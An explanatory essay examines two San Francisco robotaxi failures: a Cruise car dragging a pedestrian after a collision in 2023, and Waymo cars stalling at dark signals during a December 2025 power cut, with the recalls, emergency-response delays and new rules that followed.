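Driverless taxis in San Francisco have both moved again too soon and stayed stopped too long. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped for a twentieth of a second and drove on with her underneath. In December 2025, Waymo cars stood at junctions during a power cut while they waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go.

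### The Cruise collision second by second

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it dealt with regulators after the collision, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two reports' timelines and examined the safety engineering, which the law firm had left out.

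At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the pedestrian was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, which had no passengers, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, throwing her into the Cruise car's lane, and fled.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
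| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car 6.6 m from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over |
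| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h as it pulled over, and could have continued for up to 30 m, according to the law firm. It stopped because of a check for malfunctions in the car. The software never recognised that a person was underneath. If it had treated any wheel slip after a collision as a sign of a possible trapped person, the car would have begun to stop about two seconds earlier.

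### Why the software chose to pull over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose whether the car should stay put or pull over out of traffic, based on what the car had hit, on which side, and how severe the impact was. In this collision, it correctly classified the woman as a vulnerable person, because it classified every object that way unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large, but it got her location wrong.

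The software located impacts using its tracking data from the moment before. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. This triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

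The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this choice should not have moved it. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software still directed the car to pull over. If either the software's estimate of the impact location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The car would therefore have passed a self-check. But one of its cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them.

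The pull-over was a safety manoeuvre, meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. In a case like this, checking for people only when the learned controller is about to resume is too late. The car has to check before any movement after a collision, including movements controlled by the fallback software.

### The missing condition and the recall

Koopman argues that the car should not have moved until it was clear where every vulnerable road user was, including anyone who might be underneath. The software had tracked a pedestrian a few metres away and lost her, and the car then hit something the software presumed to be a person. No sensor detected her leaving. Under the warehouse robot's re-entry checklist, this would count as "unknown" and the car would stay stopped.

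Koopman also says that the car should have needed at least the approval of remote staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a later paper, concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. The timing supports this, since remote staff had a connection within five seconds. According to notes from a Cruise employee who later interviewed them, one operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over.

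This evidence is second-hand, because one of the two operators declined to speak to the law firm and the other did not reply. We also don't know what the operators would have decided. Cruise at first graded the crash as minor, based on the remote team's description. The clearest instruction came from the emergency crew, who arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was. Keeping the car stopped until the crew arrived would have blocked the lane for those eight minutes and during the rescue that followed, but the car blocked the lane anyway.

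Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The recall documents describe only an update to the collision-detection subsystem. They don't mention checking for people under the car or getting approval from remote staff, so a different misreading might still have caused the car to pull over.

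Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, which implies a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision over that distance.

Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of traffic quickly. In an August 2023 presentation, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, San Francisco officials complained that Cruise did not disclose how long its unexpected stops lasted, while city records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours.

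### Waymo's cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits until somebody answers. The staff send advice but do not drive the car, which normally then proceeds by itself, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

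According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC, some traffic signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stayed stopped at the junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. In an invented example, ten operators who each need 30 s per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars send 15 a minute, they rarely wait long. If they send 30, the queue grows by ten a minute and reaches 550 cars after 55 minutes. A car that joins the queue then waits more than 27 minutes.

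A power cut can make hundreds of cars stop and request help within the same hour. Averages from ordinary days don't reflect this risk, because on those days the cars request help at different times. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman, who called the stalls an "operational management failure" because too many cars needed help at once.

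Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two each. The CPUC counts these as "stoppage events", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports the number of stops as a number of vehicles when it describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

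The number of stops may overstate the problem. Waymo points out that it may include cars that were stuck in traffic or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and that it isn't always possible to tell whether a car needed help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, somebody had to fetch the vehicle.

### Blocked ambulances, fire engines and buses

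San Francisco's transport agency compiled the city's side of the evening from emergency calls and dispatch logs. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of them directly affected the fire department:

- Firefighters on their way to the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it.
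- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold at 5:53.

The first of these happened almost three hours before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote staff does not readily explain it. The agency does not say what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. Stalled Waymo cars also held up public transport in seven of the incidents, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

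To move a robotaxi, emergency crews first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each attempt takes time that the crew would save if a human driver could see them waving.

Dispatchers can also call a Waymo hotline for emergency services. That evening they made 31 calls to it, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city had the same problem in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

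Most of the reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its rides. Suspending rides stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get off it, and a car that is waiting for an answer stays where it is. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move cars themselves. The city has records of at least four and believes the true number is higher, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

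### What Waymo changed

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Waymo concluded that its cars were requesting confirmation too often, so staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The company also gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can react sooner.

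These changes should help in the next power cut, but fewer confirmations also mean that more cars will cross dark junctions on the software's judgement alone. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff refused these requests, which Waymo has not published. The confirmations mostly added delay if staff refused one request in 10,000, but if the rate was one in 50, cars will now make some crossings that staff would have stopped.

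The region marker also helps only with the problem it describes. After an earthquake, cars might send requests about rubble, crowds or closed bridges, and remote staff could again receive more than they can answer. At a city hearing in March 2026, supervisors were not convinced that Waymo's promises were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

A more general remedy would be to limit how long a car may wait in a bad place. If nobody answers its request within 30 s, for example, the car could leave the junction and wait at the kerb. This rule would need an exception for collisions, because the car in the 2023 incident dragged the pedestrian while pulling over automatically. The hotline needs a separate remedy, such as its own staff, because dispatchers' calls could still go unanswered even if cars sent fewer requests.

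### New rules in 2026

Robotaxis continued to block emergency crews in 2026. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that in July the federal vehicle-safety regulator identified a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from the manufacturers. Meanwhile, Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities by August, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026).

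Stopped robotaxis also hold up other drivers. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at a junction and finally called the police. This is one motorist's account, but the delay was similar in length to those that San Francisco documented.

After robotaxis blocked emergency crews in Texas, the state wrote new regulations that will require licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of driverless fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). San Francisco has also asked California's regulators for emergency plans. It wants companies to consult local agencies about the plans, rehearse them together, and update them as their fleets grow. A rehearsal could test the weak point of December 2025 by having several hundred simulated cars request help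 at once while dispatchers call the hotline.

In October, Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that a state rule will fine companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. That threshold is long for an emergency, since a car could hold up a fire engine for 20 minutes without reaching it. A San Francisco supervisor has also called for local fines, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

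A penalty for blocking the road gives companies a reason to move their cars sooner. Moving sooner helps at a dark traffic light but is dangerous after a collision, so the penalty should not count any time a car stays stopped because someone may be hurt.

### Bad driving or bad recovery

Better re-entry criteria cannot prevent every robotaxi incident. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents. In one of them, a car tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which police cars weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. The car misunderstood the situation and kept driving instead of stopping to ask for help, so this was a failure of ordinary driving, before any re-entry criteria would apply. After the ban, Waymo recalled its software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where people direct traffic by hand,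 according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

The Cruise collision combined a failure of driving with a failure of recovery. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian only by starting to brake 0.78 s before the impact, when she landed in its lane. It sent the brake command about half a second later. Exponent believes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had earlier warnings, since its own predictions showed the Nissan and the pedestrian on conflicting paths almost five seconds before the impact. The recovery failure came after the impact, when the car dragged her. Exponent and Koopman agree that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

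| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo at dark signals, December 2025 | Waymo car in the ambulance's way, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car knew | It had hit something, which it wrongly placed at its side | The signal had no power | Not public |
| Who could approve movement | The software alone | Remote staff, if the car had asked them | Waymo's staff, or an emergency crew after Waymo released control |
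| How long it stood still | 0.05 s | Two minutes or more in each counted stop | Long enough to delay the ambulance by 40 minutes |
| Harm | Further severe injuries to the pedestrian | Congestion and delayed public transport | Late medical help, with unknown consequences |

Cruise let the software decide when people had information it lacked. Remote staff could see and hear the collision, and a person on the street could have looked under the car. Waymo asked for human approval in a situation its software usually handled well, which took up its operators' time with routine crossings. A single rule for all stops would not have solved both problems, because more human approval would have helped at Cruise and less would have helped at Waymo.

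The harms are also difficult to compare. The pedestrian's injuries are well documented, while the effects of a late ambulance or fire crew depend on an emergency the robotaxi company may never hear about. A company that weighs the harm from waiting, as in the waiting-time model, will underestimate it if it counts only its passengers' lost time.

### What the public figures leave out

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies involved. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and states that it cannot guarantee that they are accurate or complete. Large parts of its published analysis are redacted, including most of the section on how the software responded after the collision. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

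Cruise's first public account of the collision left out the recovery. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not point it out in its first meetings with regulators, and the video it showed to journalists ended before the dragging began. Cruise says it played or tried to play the full video to officials, and the law firm found no proof that it had meant to mislead them. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Anyone relying on Cruise's early account would have classified the case as a collision caused by a human driver. The first news articles, by contrast, blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan.

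Companies now report more about stalls, but much of the information is still confidential. They did not have to report stalls in detail until a CPUC decision in 2024, as the CPUC acknowledged at the time. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* now requires companies with more than 300 passenger trips a quarter to report every stall. Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly data, so San Francisco cannot see where the stops happened or how long they lasted, and cannot check whether cars tend to stall near fire stations or hospitals.

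The largest gap is that no public count includes the cars that stop, wait and drive on safely, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how often re-entry fails. The closest figure is Waymo's 96%, or about 1,530 stops that ended with the car driving on. It doesn't show how long the cars waited or whether each restart was safe. Even if all 1,530 restarts were harmless, the true rate of harmful ones could be as high as one in 500, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater, because the restarts all happened in one city on one day and many had the same cause.
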